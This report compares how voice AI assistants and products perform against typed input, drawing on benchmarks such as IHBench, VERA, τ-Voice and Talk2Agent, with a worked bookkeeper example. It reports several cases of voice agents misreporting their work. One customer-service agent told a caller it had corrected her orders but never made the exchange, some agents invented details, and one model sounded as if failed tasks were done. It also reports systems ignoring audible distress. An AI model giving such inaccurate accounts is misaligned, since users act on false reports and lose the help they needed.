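A small test can easily miss a large difference. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant the same 100 questions by typing and by speaking. It gets 80 right when she types and 75 when she speaks, including 15 it gets right only when typed and 10 only when spoken. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.42, meaning that if the assistant were equally accurate in both channels, a split at least this uneven would turn up 42% of the time. The difference is therefore not statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval, a range of true gaps compatible with her data, runs from 13 points worse in speech to 3 points better, so her test can't rule out a loss large enough to matter to her.

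An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the channels differ. The tester first chooses an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference between channels that she will treat as unimportant. She then looks for evidence against the assumption that the true difference is at least that large. The usual method, two one-sided tests, came out of drug research. One test is for whether speech could be worse than text by the margin or more, and the other is for whether it could be better by at least that much. If she can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, she counts the channels as equivalent. In practice, she checks that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

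The table shows the results of both kinds of test for four cases, with a margin of 2 points. The intervals for task fulfilment in IHBench are calculated from its published test results.

| Comparison | Speech minus text, in points | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's 100 questions | −5.0 | −13.2 to +3.2 | no | no |
| Six Gemini configurations | −0.7 | −1.7 to +0.3 | no | yes |
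| Nine open-weight configurations | −7.9 | −8.8 to −7.0 | yes | no |
| An imagined test of 28,000 questions | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | yes | yes |

Neither the bookkeeper nor the Gemini comparison found a significant difference, but only the Gemini comparison had enough data to rule out a difference large enough to matter. In the imagined test, the channels do differ, but the difference is too small to be important. The bookkeeper's results are so scattered that she would need about 1,700 questions to rule out a gap of more than 2 points, even if her measured gap were exactly zero.

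Whether a model passes can depend on the margin chosen. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) used a margin of 10 points when comparing typed facts with images of the same facts. With enough trials, a model could lose nine points and still pass. Salimi and colleagues tried margins of 2, 3 and 5 points. The Gemini group passed even at 2 points, while the open-weight group failed at all three margins.

The Gemini result applies to the six configurations pooled. With 428 interruptions and the same scatter, the interval for a single configuration would extend about 2.4 points either side of its measured gap, so no configuration could have passed the 2-point test on its own. The pooled test also treats its 2,568 differences as independent, although each of the 428 interruptions appears six times. If an interruption that is hard to follow when spoken is hard for all six configurations, the true interval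 is wider than the table's. The result is still good evidence against a gap like the open-weight models', but weaker evidence that any particular Gemini model is within 2 points.

A small average gap also does not mean that the model replied equally well to each caller in both channels. The published results imply that the Gemini models' task score for a given interruption, averaged over three runs, typically differed by about 0.3 between audio and text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some replies were better in audio and others in text, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the average. The channel may not have caused these differences, because simply rerunning the same input would produce as much scatter if it changed the judge's preference about a quarter of the time.

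### Comparing a speech model with its own language model

Billa's study of cascades, introduced earlier, compares individual answers from four native speech models and five cascades on six tasks. The words alone are enough for four of the tasks: trivia questions, common-sense questions, sorting news by topic, and judging whether a review is positive. The other two, recognising emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue, depend partly on the voice.

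None of these comparisons uses the original typed question, but a cascade comes close to a typed test because its language model answers from text. Transcript quality also mattered little on the clean recordings. When Billa replaced a large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with a small one, the cascade gave nearly the same answers on the news, review and common-sense tasks, which contain few details like account numbers.

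Billa measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two systems would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each system gives each answer. If two systems each use four news topics equally often, they will match by chance on 25% of items. If they match on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.93. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

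Kappa does not correct for agreement that arises because both systems are good at the task. Two systems that each classify 83% of news items correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would have a kappa of about 0.60. Ultravox, one of the native speech models, had a kappa of 0.93 with the cascade built on its own language model, so the two must share most of their mistakes.

On common-sense questions, the kappa between the model's answers to typed and spoken versions was 0.78. With five options used about equally often, that means the answers differed on roughly 18% of the questions. A significance test found no significant difference in error rates (p = 0.29), so someone who compared only the scores would have missed these changes.

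Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its cascade, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. This is evidence that processing the sound directly can change answers even when the words contain everything the model needs. However, the cascade's language model may not exactly match the one inside Qwen2-Audio if audio training also changed the latter.

### Why the language model has to match

If a tester compares Ultravox, which contains a Llama model, with a cascade that contains a Qwen model, some answers will differ because Llama and Qwen reason differently. Billa measured this effect using kappa, a measure of agreement. On common-sense questions, Ultravox's kappa was 0.65 with a Qwen-based cascade and 0.78 with the Llama-based one. On sarcasm, it was 0.25 with the Qwen-based cascade and 0.55 with the Llama-based one. If 0.78 is taken as the reference point for sarcasm too, the Qwen-based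 cascade fell short by 0.53, and 0.30 of that came from the different language model. A tester who used only the Qwen-based cascade would have wrongly attributed that part, more than half of the shortfall, to speech processing.

Two models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in where they make mistakes. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) gave identical transcripts of emotional speech to two OpenAI models, one that accepts only text and one that also accepts audio. Their accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points on any data set. But on one set, the audio-capable model made fewer mistakes where the emotional cues conflicted more, and the text-only model showed no such pattern. Both had received only text, so the difference came from the models. An experimenter who used the text-only model for typed items and the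 audio-capable model for spoken ones could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the channel.

### Background noise

Noise affects only the recording, not the typed question, so any accuracy a model loses to it adds directly to the gap between speech and text. Billa mixed the recordings with babble, the sound of several people talking at once, at four levels. At the loudest, 0 decibels, the babble was as strong as the speaker's voice.

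At that level, the cascade with the large recogniser lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points across the news, review and common-sense tasks. The native models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on the reviews and common-sense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model than any Gemini in IHBench, fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on the reviews. It went from 2 points ahead of the cascade on clean recordings to 5.6 points behind.

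Gemini and the cascade contain different language models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of native speech processing. The 10-point drop is easier to interpret because both scores are Gemini's. Billa attributes the cascade's resilience to Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. A cascade with a weaker recogniser might be less resilient.

Babble imitates a busy café or an open-plan office fairly well. A car has engine noise, wind and perhaps a radio, which may be easier or harder for a given model. The bookkeeper could use Billa's method with recordings from her own car, asking the same questions while parked and while driving, and count how many more the assistant gets wrong on the motorway.

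### Spoken Arabic

The equivalence result for Gemini comes from English. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks*, tested English and Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and writing. Each item has a picture, a spoken question and three spoken options. They ran Google's Gemma 4 12B in two ways. In one, the model answered directly from the recording. In the other, it transcribed the recording and a second copy of the same model answered from the transcript and the picture. The development set of 500 items gave these results:

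| Language | Answering from the recording | Answering from its own transcript |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Arabic | 50.0% | 68.4% |

With 500 items, the English difference of 3.6 points could be due to chance, but the Arabic difference of 18.4 points is far too large for that. The full gap between typed and spoken Arabic is probably wider than that, since the original typed questions would have had no transcription errors.

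AlDahoul and Zaki think that Gemma recognises the Arabic speech well enough but does poorly at combining it with the image. The jump in accuracy after transcription fits this explanation. But they also found that Gemma produced the worst Arabic transcripts of the three recognisers they examined, with wrong words and invented phrases, so it is probably weak at both tasks.

Some of the loss comes from the use of Arabic and would occur in typing too. On a related task with typed statements, Gemma scored 92.0% in English and 81.6% in Arabic, a drop of about 10 points. With recordings, the drop was 32 points. The questions differ, so the difference between the two drops is not a precise measure of the effect of speech, but speech seems to have made Gemma's weakness in Arabic much worse.

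Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.4% on spoken English but 78.0% on spoken Arabic. AlDahoul and Zaki did not test it on the same questions in text, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to speech. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash lost less than a point between English and Arabic on the typed statements, so Arabic does not always lower a model's score by 19 points. Evidence that Gemini performs equally well on typed and spoken English is therefore a poor reason to expect the same in Arabic.

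Both tasks belong to ImageEval 2026, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same questions. Its spoken part builds on *Said Aloud, Read Different* (2026), a paper by Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues about instability between channels. Its typed part ranks systems by "contrastive instability", which is unrelated to changing channels. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) define this measure in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* as the share of items where a system gets at least one label wrong, out of those where it gets at least one right. For a system that always picks exactly one of the three statements as true, this is its error rate.

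Pasa and colleagues also give item-by-item results for their own system, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 1,000 items typed in English and Arabic. The model answered 897 correctly in both languages, 52 only in English, 7 only in Arabic, and 44 in neither. It got 45 more items right in English than in Arabic, but 59 items were right in one language and wrong in the other. A developer could tabulate typed and spoken answers in the same way.

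### Real voices and accents

Much of the English evidence comparing typed and spoken requests uses synthetic voices, including all of IHBench's comparison and those of Billa's tasks that can be solved from the words alone. Synthetic voices may make speech look easier for models than it is, because real speakers hesitate, swallow syllables and restart sentences.

There is little evidence on accent and dialect. Modern Standard Arabic differs a good deal from the Arabic people speak at home in Cairo or Casablanca, so AlDahoul and Zaki's results can't show how a model handles those dialects. IHBench takes its voices from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers, and gives each conversation its own voice, but its equivalence test pools them all. Pooling can hide a serious problem for a minority of speakers. If the model scored 15 points lower for one caller in ten because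 of their accent, and no lower for the other nine, the average gap would be 1.5 points, within the test's 2-point margin.

Du, Liu and colleagues built *CCFQA*, a benchmark of spoken and written factual questions in several languages, because existing reliability tests focus mainly on text, images and English. To compare accents within a language, a developer would need a similar test that matches spoken and written questions and includes enough speakers of each accent to report results separately.

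### Facts that reach only one channel

A model may give a fact when asked in writing but not when asked aloud. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) reports experiments that used further training to change particular facts in a model, then asked about them in text, speech and images. With four ordinary methods of training on text, the model gave the new fact for 93–100% of typed queries, but only 29–48% of spoken ones and 5–12% of those shown as images.

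This could matter to the bookkeeper after a tax change. If the developer taught the assistant the new threshold through text alone, its typed answer might be up to date while its spoken answer still used last year's figure. A product that looks up the threshold in a current document might avoid this problem. Comparing typed and spoken answers before the update would not have revealed it, because both would have used the same figure.

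### Which speech gaps to expect elsewhere

The tendency for speech to get worse answers than text seems more general than the size of the gap. When the words contain everything the model needs, these experiments give several reasons to expect worse answers from speech and little reason to expect better ones. Good performance on typed requests is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well the same model will do by voice, and as a reasonable estimate only where someone has shown that the gap is small.

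The gap between typed and spoken requests varies by model. The loss of about 8 points in IHBench is for a group of open-weight models handling interrupted calls in English, and some models in that group may lose much less. Open weights are unlikely to be the cause, since these models also differ from Gemini in size and training. The Gemini models scored nearly the same on text and speech, which shows that a native speech model can largely avoid the loss, at least with clear synthetic English.

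The losses in Arabic and in background babble are specific to the models tested, but language and noise are worth checking for any assistant, because both change what the model has to extract from the sound and a test in quiet English measures neither effect. If the bookkeeper's assistant runs one of the Gemini models from IHBench and she asks plain questions in English from a quiet office, the published evidence gives her some reason to expect voice to be about as accurate as typing. She has much less reason to expect this when she is on the motorway or when a client asks in Arabic.

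## Voice and text products compared as users meet them

When users switch from typing to speaking in an AI product, they often switch models too. OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026 around two new models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Someone who types a question to ChatGPT and then asks it aloud may therefore get answers from two different models.

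Computing time and tools can also change. According to Engadget's *How to use ChatGPT's new, more natural Voice Mode for conversations*, paying users get GPT-Live-1 and can set its "intelligence" to Instant, Medium or High, while free users get the mini version without that setting. To share a screen or video, users have to switch back to the previous voice model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* says the voice model passes questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to the company's latest frontier model, then brings the result back into the conversation.

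If the bookkeeper's assistant works like this, different models may answer different spoken questions. The voice model might answer a question about a filing deadline itself but pass one that spans two tax years to another model. Her record of typed answers could then be a better guide to how the assistant handles hard spoken questions than easy ones, and she might not be able to tell which model had answered.

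She could avoid most of this by dictating. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) explains that in dictation the app turns the recording into a text message, whereas in voice mode the user talks with the assistant and hears the reply. If the dictated message goes to the text model, dictation works like a cascade, except that she can correct the transcript before sending it.

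The bookkeeper can use a comparison between a voice product and a text product to judge what to expect if she switches from one to the other. She can't conclude from it that speech caused the difference, so it is little help in predicting how another voice product, or the next version of the same one, will perform. New versions arrive quickly; OpenAI began releasing GPT-Live-1.1 in October 2026, three months after GPT-Live-1.

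### The voice reasoning gap

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a very large difference between voice and text products in September 2025. Its benchmark, VERA, has 2,931 spoken items taken from five existing text benchmarks. Language models removed questions that depended on a diagram or gave a listener too much to remember, and rewrote the rest for speech, for example changing "2024" to "twenty twenty-four". A synthetic voice then read the rewritten questions aloud.

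The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the systems. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are text models from OpenAI, and GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort here. GPT-realtime is OpenAI's voice model from the same period. LiveAnswer is a cascade that Lin and colleagues built around GPT-5.

| Kind of question | GPT-5 (text) | GPT-4o (text) | LiveAnswer (voice) | GPT-realtime (voice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
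| Competition mathematics | 74.8 | 10.4 | 59.1 | 6.1 |
| Web research | 12.3 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Graduate science | 42.2 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 13.0 |
| Finding details in long documents | 80.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Factual recall | 48.3 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| Average | 51.7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5 solved 86 of the 115 competition maths problems in text, and GPT-realtime solved 7 by voice. The gap on factual recall was much smaller, about 21 points. The factual questions are closer to what the bookkeeper would ask in the car, because they take about eight seconds to say, compared with 44 seconds for an average maths problem.

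Lin and colleagues call this difference the voice reasoning gap. They acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of the channel, because the systems differ in architecture and training. They also chose not to use a voice model with typed input as the baseline because, they argue, such a model is still built for speed. That choice is sensible for measuring how far voice products trail the best text products, but it leaves out a comparison of speech and text within the same model.

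The results for GPT-4o suggest that most of the gap has little to do with sound. GPT-4o received the questions as text and still solved only 12 of the maths problems, so about 64 of the 69 points are a difference between two text models. handyai, in *Model Drop*, describes OpenAI's voice models before 2026's GPT-Realtime-2 as a speech wrapper around GPT-4o-era reasoning, which would make GPT-4o the fairer comparison. On average, GPT-realtime trailed GPT-4o by 5.2 points and GPT-5 by 40.4.

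GPT-realtime trailed GPT-4o by 10 points on factual recall over 1,000 questions, a gap too large to be due to chance. However, VERA's results table marks web search as enabled for both text models but not for GPT-realtime, and web search is an advantage on factual questions.

### Thinking before speaking

Lin and colleagues think the problem has more to do with speaking than hearing. A text model can work through a problem and correct mistakes before it answers, while a realtime voice system has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said. If this explanation is right, the bookkeeper could get worse answers by voice even when the model understands every word.

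Lin and colleagues looked at two possible remedies, one of which was extra thinking time. In its thinking mode, Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, waited 15.1 seconds before speaking instead of 2.4, and its average score fell slightly, from 1.7% to 1.5%. They conclude that extra thinking time brings negligible gains. But the model scored zero on the maths problems in both modes, so they were probably too hard for it however long it had. A test with a stronger model would have been more informative. Extra effort did not help consistently in text either. GPT-5's maths score fell from 74.8% at low effort to 63.5% at high effort, although its average over all five kinds of question rose by about two points.

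The other remedy was LiveAnswer, which separates reasoning from speaking. GPT-5 works from a transcript of the question, and a smaller, faster model, Llama 3.3, turns GPT-5's reasoning into something to say aloud. This raised the maths score to 59.1%, far above GPT-realtime's but still 15.7 points below GPT-5's in text. Lin and colleagues attribute most of that gap to Llama 3.3, which introduced contradictions when it put the reasoning into fluent speech.

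The narrator lowered scores most on questions about long documents, where an answer had to match a passage exactly. LiveAnswer scored 0.2% on those questions and GPT-5 scored 80.8%. This gap accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between their averages. Without it, LiveAnswer's average would be 11 points below GPT-5's instead of 25.

So an assistant can understand a spoken question, work out the right answer and then say the wrong thing. This would most affect the bookkeeper when exact words or digits matter, as with a reference number or the wording of a rule. A written copy of the answer would help only if it came from the reasoning model, because a transcript of what the narrator said would contain the same error.

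### What Big Bench Audio can show

Voice models have improved greatly since VERA. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers with five levels of reasoning effort (minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh). It scored 96.6% on the Big Bench Audio test at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, an independent testing company's comparison of voice models.

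Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 reasoning questions spoken in 23 synthetic voices, according to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' methodology. A quarter of the questions ask whether a conclusion follows from a chain of statements about who is related to whom. Hugging Face's *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* explains that when a model replies aloud, the graders transcribe the reply and an AI judge compares it with the official answer.

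The effort setting affects the score more than the model version does. At minimal effort, GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8%, nearly ten points below its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-1.5, at 81.4%. OpenAI's announcement gives an improvement of 15.2% over GPT-Realtime-1.5, which matches the difference in points between 81.4% and GPT-Realtime-2's score at high effort. But the model's default effort setting is low, and Artificial Analysis lists no score for that setting. The score is presumably between the 71.8% at minimal effort and the 93.3% at medium.

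OpenAI also reports a gain of 13.8% on Audio MultiChallenge, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions, stays consistent and handles a speaker's corrections over several turns of conversation. That result comes from xhigh, the most demanding setting. A developer who keeps the default setting therefore can't expect either advertised gain in full, and the bookkeeper probably doesn't know which setting her app uses.

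A score of 96.6% on Big Bench Audio does not show that the voice reasoning gap has closed. Artificial Analysis gives 83.3% on the same test for OpenAI's August 2025 voice model, which is probably the GPT-realtime that solved 7 of VERA's 115 competition maths problems. Since a model can evidently do well on Big Bench Audio and still fail almost completely at competition maths, a score 13 points higher is weak evidence of better maths performance.

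By late November 2026 the test had also become too easy to separate the best voice models. Ming-3.0-audio-flash scored 99.8%, and 14 of the 43 entries were above 95%. These scores show that current voice models can follow a moderately complicated spoken argument. The comparison includes only models that take speech and reply in speech, so it can't be used to judge how the same products' text models would do on harder questions.

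### Response time and accuracy

In VERA, no voice system that started to respond within 1.5 seconds averaged more than 11% accuracy. Lin and colleagues saw this as a conflict between speed and reasoning. Artificial Analysis lists several newer models at two levels of reasoning, so readers can see how much more accurate each model becomes with more reasoning and how much slower its replies become. The scores are for Big Bench Audio, and the times are measured from the end of the question to the first sound of the reply.

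| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8%, 1.12 s | 96.6%, 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8%, 0.97 s | 95.8%, 1.21 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 62.7%, 0.85 s | 74.7%, 4.28 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3%, 0.96 s | 96.6%, 2.99 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7%, 1.18 s | 97.7%, 1.35 s |

More reasoning raised the score of every model in the table by 6 to 25 points, so extra thinking time can help voice models, at least on questions of this difficulty. The added wait ranged from almost nothing to more than three seconds.

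*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI article from around the launch of GPT-Realtime-2, gives the model's delay at high effort as 2.33 seconds, twice the time in the November table. OpenAI may have made the model faster, or the measurements may differ in some other way. According to the article, live conversation works best with a delay of under half a second. None of the models in the table achieves this.

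Time to first audio also differs from time to an answer. Developers can have GPT-Realtime-2 open with a short phrase such as "let me check that" while it works on the request, so the user hears a voice sooner but doesn't get the answer any earlier.

Users seem to prefer quick replies whether or not the system completes the task. Artificial Analysis (2026) asked people which voice model they preferred in live conversations and found that faster models generally rated higher. The favourite in August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal effort, completed 74.6% of its tasks. In some conversations, it sounded as though it had carried out the request when the final step had failed. By November, the newer Gemini 3.8 Live completed 93.2% of its tasks but was still slightly less popular.

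### Customer service in text and on the phone

An assistant that can change orders or bookings acts by itself, whereas a wrong answer from one that only talks does no harm until someone acts on it. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. For example, an AI caller might ask to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct a delivery address. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the caller the necessary information.

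Ray and colleagues tested voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI in two conditions. In clean speech, callers had American accents, did not interrupt and called from a silent room, although over a telephone-quality line. In realistic speech, callers had a range of accents, spoke over street or household noise, and interrupted, coughed or talked to someone else. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks.

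| Voice system | Clean speech | Realistic speech | Points lost from text to clean speech | Points lost from clean to realistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 54 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 36 | 14 |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 34 | 12 |

These are averages over the three businesses. Ray and colleagues also give figures of 42–68% for clean speech and 29–43% for realistic speech, but those are for the shop only and combine two runs.

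Most of the loss occurs before noise or unfamiliar accents are added. The step from text to clean speech accounts for more than 90% of Google's total gap and nearly three-quarters of the gap for the other two. As in VERA, though, this step changes the model as well as the channel. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length, completed 54% of the tasks. Even in text, it scored about 30 points below GPT-5 and only 3 points above xAI's voice system in clean speech.

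That small difference combines large ones in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 completed 76% of the shop tasks and xAI's system 48%, but in the telephone company's tasks GPT-4.1 completed 34% and xAI's system 58%. So it would be wrong to treat the 30 points as the effect of less reasoning and the 3 points as the effect of speech. The comparison does show that a voice product can trail the best text model by a wide margin and still beat another text model on some jobs.

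Mishearing explains only some of the voice systems' failures. Ray and colleagues examined 43 failed calls. The calls involved tasks that two text models could do but most of the voice systems could not, even with clean speech. The simulated caller was at fault in 9 of them. In the other 34, the agent made a logical error in 13, misheard something in 10, invented something in 6, and ran out of time or stopped responding in 5.

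Many calls went wrong at the identity check, where agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. An agent that fails there can't do anything else for the caller. In the call about the jigsaw, the agent looked up an email address that the caller had never given. It later corrected her profile, told her it had also corrected her orders, and never made the exchange. A caller who relied on what the agent said would not have known that her order still had the wrong puzzle and the wrong address.

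To find out what makes realistic speech harder, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the shop tasks. Accents lowered the average by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between systems. xAI's system fell from 48% to 30%, OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, and Google's by one point.

Small effects in this test are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. OpenAI's system completed 71% of the clean shop tasks in the run behind the main results but averaged 67.5% over two runs, so it scored about 64% in the second. Given that seven-point difference, the four-point effect of noise may not mean much. The 18-point drop for xAI's system is harder to explain this way. But the test used only five synthetic voices to represent a range of accents, and some also had instructions to sound hurried, distracted or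 far away, so accent may not be the whole reason for the drop.

Newer systems do much better. On τ-Voice 2.0, a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports scores of 71.6% for Grok Voice 3.0 and 82.8% for Phonic 1.1. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 38.8%, close to the 35% that Ray and colleagues measured for the same model in realistic speech. Without a text model's score on the same version, it is unclear how much of the gap between voice and text remains.

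GPT-Live-1's performance can depend heavily on a text model that the caller never hears. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes how developers can have GPT-Live-1 pass reasoning and actions to a text model of their choice. On customer-service tasks, the voice model scored 74.5% with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 59.3% with another OpenAI model, Sol, at low effort. The two combinations scored nearly the same on Big Bench Audio, at 90.1% and 89.0%. GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort scored higher than both on that test, but only 39.8% on the customer-service tasks.

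The comparison with GPT-Realtime-2 is not quite fair, because GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions to hand tasks over and faced a slightly different simulated caller. Earlier in November, Artificial Analysis also noted that each GPT-Live-1 score came from a single trial. Still, a 15-point difference between two versions of the same voice gives the bookkeeper good reason not to judge an assistant by how it sounds.

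### Spoken instructions for a text agent

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of speech by using the same text agent throughout. A language model rewrote task instructions for agents that operate a computer so that people could say them, and volunteers read them aloud, producing about 32 hours of recordings. A speech recogniser or an audio-capable model then turns each recording back into text for the agent, which is roughly what happens when a user dictates.

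On 351 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 61.8% from the original typed instructions and between 55.4% and 59.3% from the human recordings, depending on the transcription method. A weaker agent built on a Qwen model fell from 41.7% to 36.7%. Dictation therefore lowered completion rates by 2.5 to 6.4 points, far less than the gaps VERA and τ-Voice found between whole products. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting of the instructions, since the typed baseline used the original wording.

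Chiba and colleagues checked the effect of rewriting on a second set, 60 longer tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They used synthetic speech for these because running every task with all ten human recordings would have cost too much. The agent scored 40.8% with the original text and 36.4% with the rewritten text. Scores varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance, but it suggests that rewording a task can lower scores as much as speaking it aloud.

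The choice of recogniser mattered far more. With Gemini transcribing the speech, the agent scored 40.8%, the same as with the original text, but with Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser, it scored 24.2%. On the desktop tasks, Parakeet had been only two or three points behind the best recognisers. The longer instructions took nearly two minutes to read aloud, compared with 12 seconds for the desktop ones, and long instructions full of filenames and paths give a recogniser many more chances to make a mistake that makes the task fail.

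As with transcripts of pictured questions, the share of wrong words poorly predicts whether the agent will succeed. Across 500 combinations of task and interface, its correlation with task completion was only 0.22.

Chiba and colleagues therefore propose measuring which of a task's requirements survive in the transcript. They list everything in the instruction that the task's grader checks, mark each item as kept or lost, and calculate the score a perfect agent could get from what is left. Suppose the bookkeeper dictates an instruction to put a total in a particular file, and the grader gives credit only if both the total and the file are right. If the transcript keeps the total but garbles the filename, half the requirements survive, but even a perfect agent would score zero. This measure had a correlation of 0.47 with actual task completion, and it can be calculated without running the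 agent.

It can also show improvements that don't appear in the agent's results. When a language model corrected Parakeet's transcripts using terms from the user's own files, the score available to a perfect agent rose from 7.7% to 23.2% over 50 tasks, but the real agent's score stayed at about 22.7%. Real agents can exceed this supposed maximum because they sometimes guess a garbled filename correctly. On the 15 tasks that depended most on the user's files, the same correction raised the real agent's score from 40.6% to 52.5%.

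The speakers all read from complete scripts, which people seldom do when they talk to a computer. Chiba and colleagues point out that real users may leave out a file path, paraphrase it or clarify it in conversation. The bookkeeper is more likely to ask for "the March invoices" than to spell out where they are. That request is easier to transcribe correctly, but the agent then has to work out where the files are.

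## Inputs whose words, voice and pictures disagree

Dictation keeps a user's words but discards the sound of her voice, which doesn't matter when a bookkeeper asks about a filing deadline. But if a caller says "everything's fine" while crying, a system that responds exactly as it would to the typed words is responding wrongly, even though its behaviour is consistent between channels.

Matched items can't reveal this failure, so a tester has to keep the words fixed, change the delivery, and check whether the system's behaviour changes when it should. A cascade that forwards only a transcript will always fail this test, but a native speech model might pass.

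### Three phone calls

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, ran the reversed test on four commercial realtime voice systems. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and the faster Qwen3.5 Omni Flash), one from OpenAI (GPT-Realtime-2) and one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live). Each system played the agent in three kinds of call:

- An emergency dispatcher rings back a number that has just dropped. The caller says it was an accident and everything is fine, either calmly or while crying. The dispatcher should arrange for someone to check on the crying caller.
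- A bank officer asks whether a customer authorised a transfer of $8,400. The customer says yes, in a calm or a frightened voice. Fear could mean that someone is forcing the customer to pay, so the officer should escalate the case instead of approving the transfer.
- A recruiter asks for volunteers for a food drive. The caller agrees, either sincerely or with mocking sarcasm. The recruiter should not sign up the sarcastic caller.

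Both versions of a call open with the same words in a synthetic voice. GPT-5.5 then writes the caller's lines without stating the emotion, and adds tags that control how the speech software reads them. Bartelds and colleagues ran each version five times on each system, for 20 calls per version and 120 in all.

| Call | Decision that fits the words | Crying, frightened or sarcastic voice | Calm or sincere voice |
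|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency callback | End the call | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Bank transfer | Approve | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Volunteering | Sign up | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The systems made the decision that matched the words in 119 of the 120 calls. That decision was right in the 60 calm or sincere calls and wrong in 59 of the other 60. In the remaining call, GPT-Realtime-2 did not approve the frightened customer's transfer. Bartelds and colleagues point out that someone who reviewed only the transcripts would miss the failure, since the words describe an ordinary call.

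Five runs per system is very few. A system that ended such calls only 55% of the time would still end five in a row about once in 20 attempts. The pattern across all four systems is much more reliable, but every run of a given version starts from the same recording, so the result depends on three emotional opening clips. More runs would not show how the systems treat other voices. Real distress may also sound different from synthetic crying and is often less obvious. A system that ignores obvious crying seems unlikely to act on subtler signs.

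Five people listened to the opening clips without knowing which emotion to expect. They heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgements of the emotional clips, but also heard it in 4 of 15 judgements of the neutral ones. This doesn't undermine the main result, which depends on the emotional clips, but it makes the neutral clips a less reliable standard for how a calm caller sounds.

### Perception without action

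The systems ignored the crying even though they could detect distress in a speaker's voice when asked about it. Bartelds and colleagues played each opening clip on its own 20 times, asking whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably answered yes for the emotional clips and did so less often for the neutral ones. Omni Plus made no mistakes. The words alone don't explain these results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given only the transcripts, never answered yes for distress or fear and did so 5 times in 20 for sarcasm.

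Qwen3.5 Omni Flash often misjudged the speaker's tone. It described the crying caller as distressed every time, but it also described the calm caller that way in 15 of 20 runs. It reported fear in both bank clips every time. It called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs and the sarcastic one in only 4. But its decisions on the calls were nearly the same as the other three systems', so you can't tell from a wrong decision whether a system failed to detect the emotion or detected it and didn't act on it.

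Asking directly about emotion also prompts the system to listen for it. The answers show that three of the systems can recognise emotion from the sound when asked, but they don't show whether the systems do so during a call about something else.

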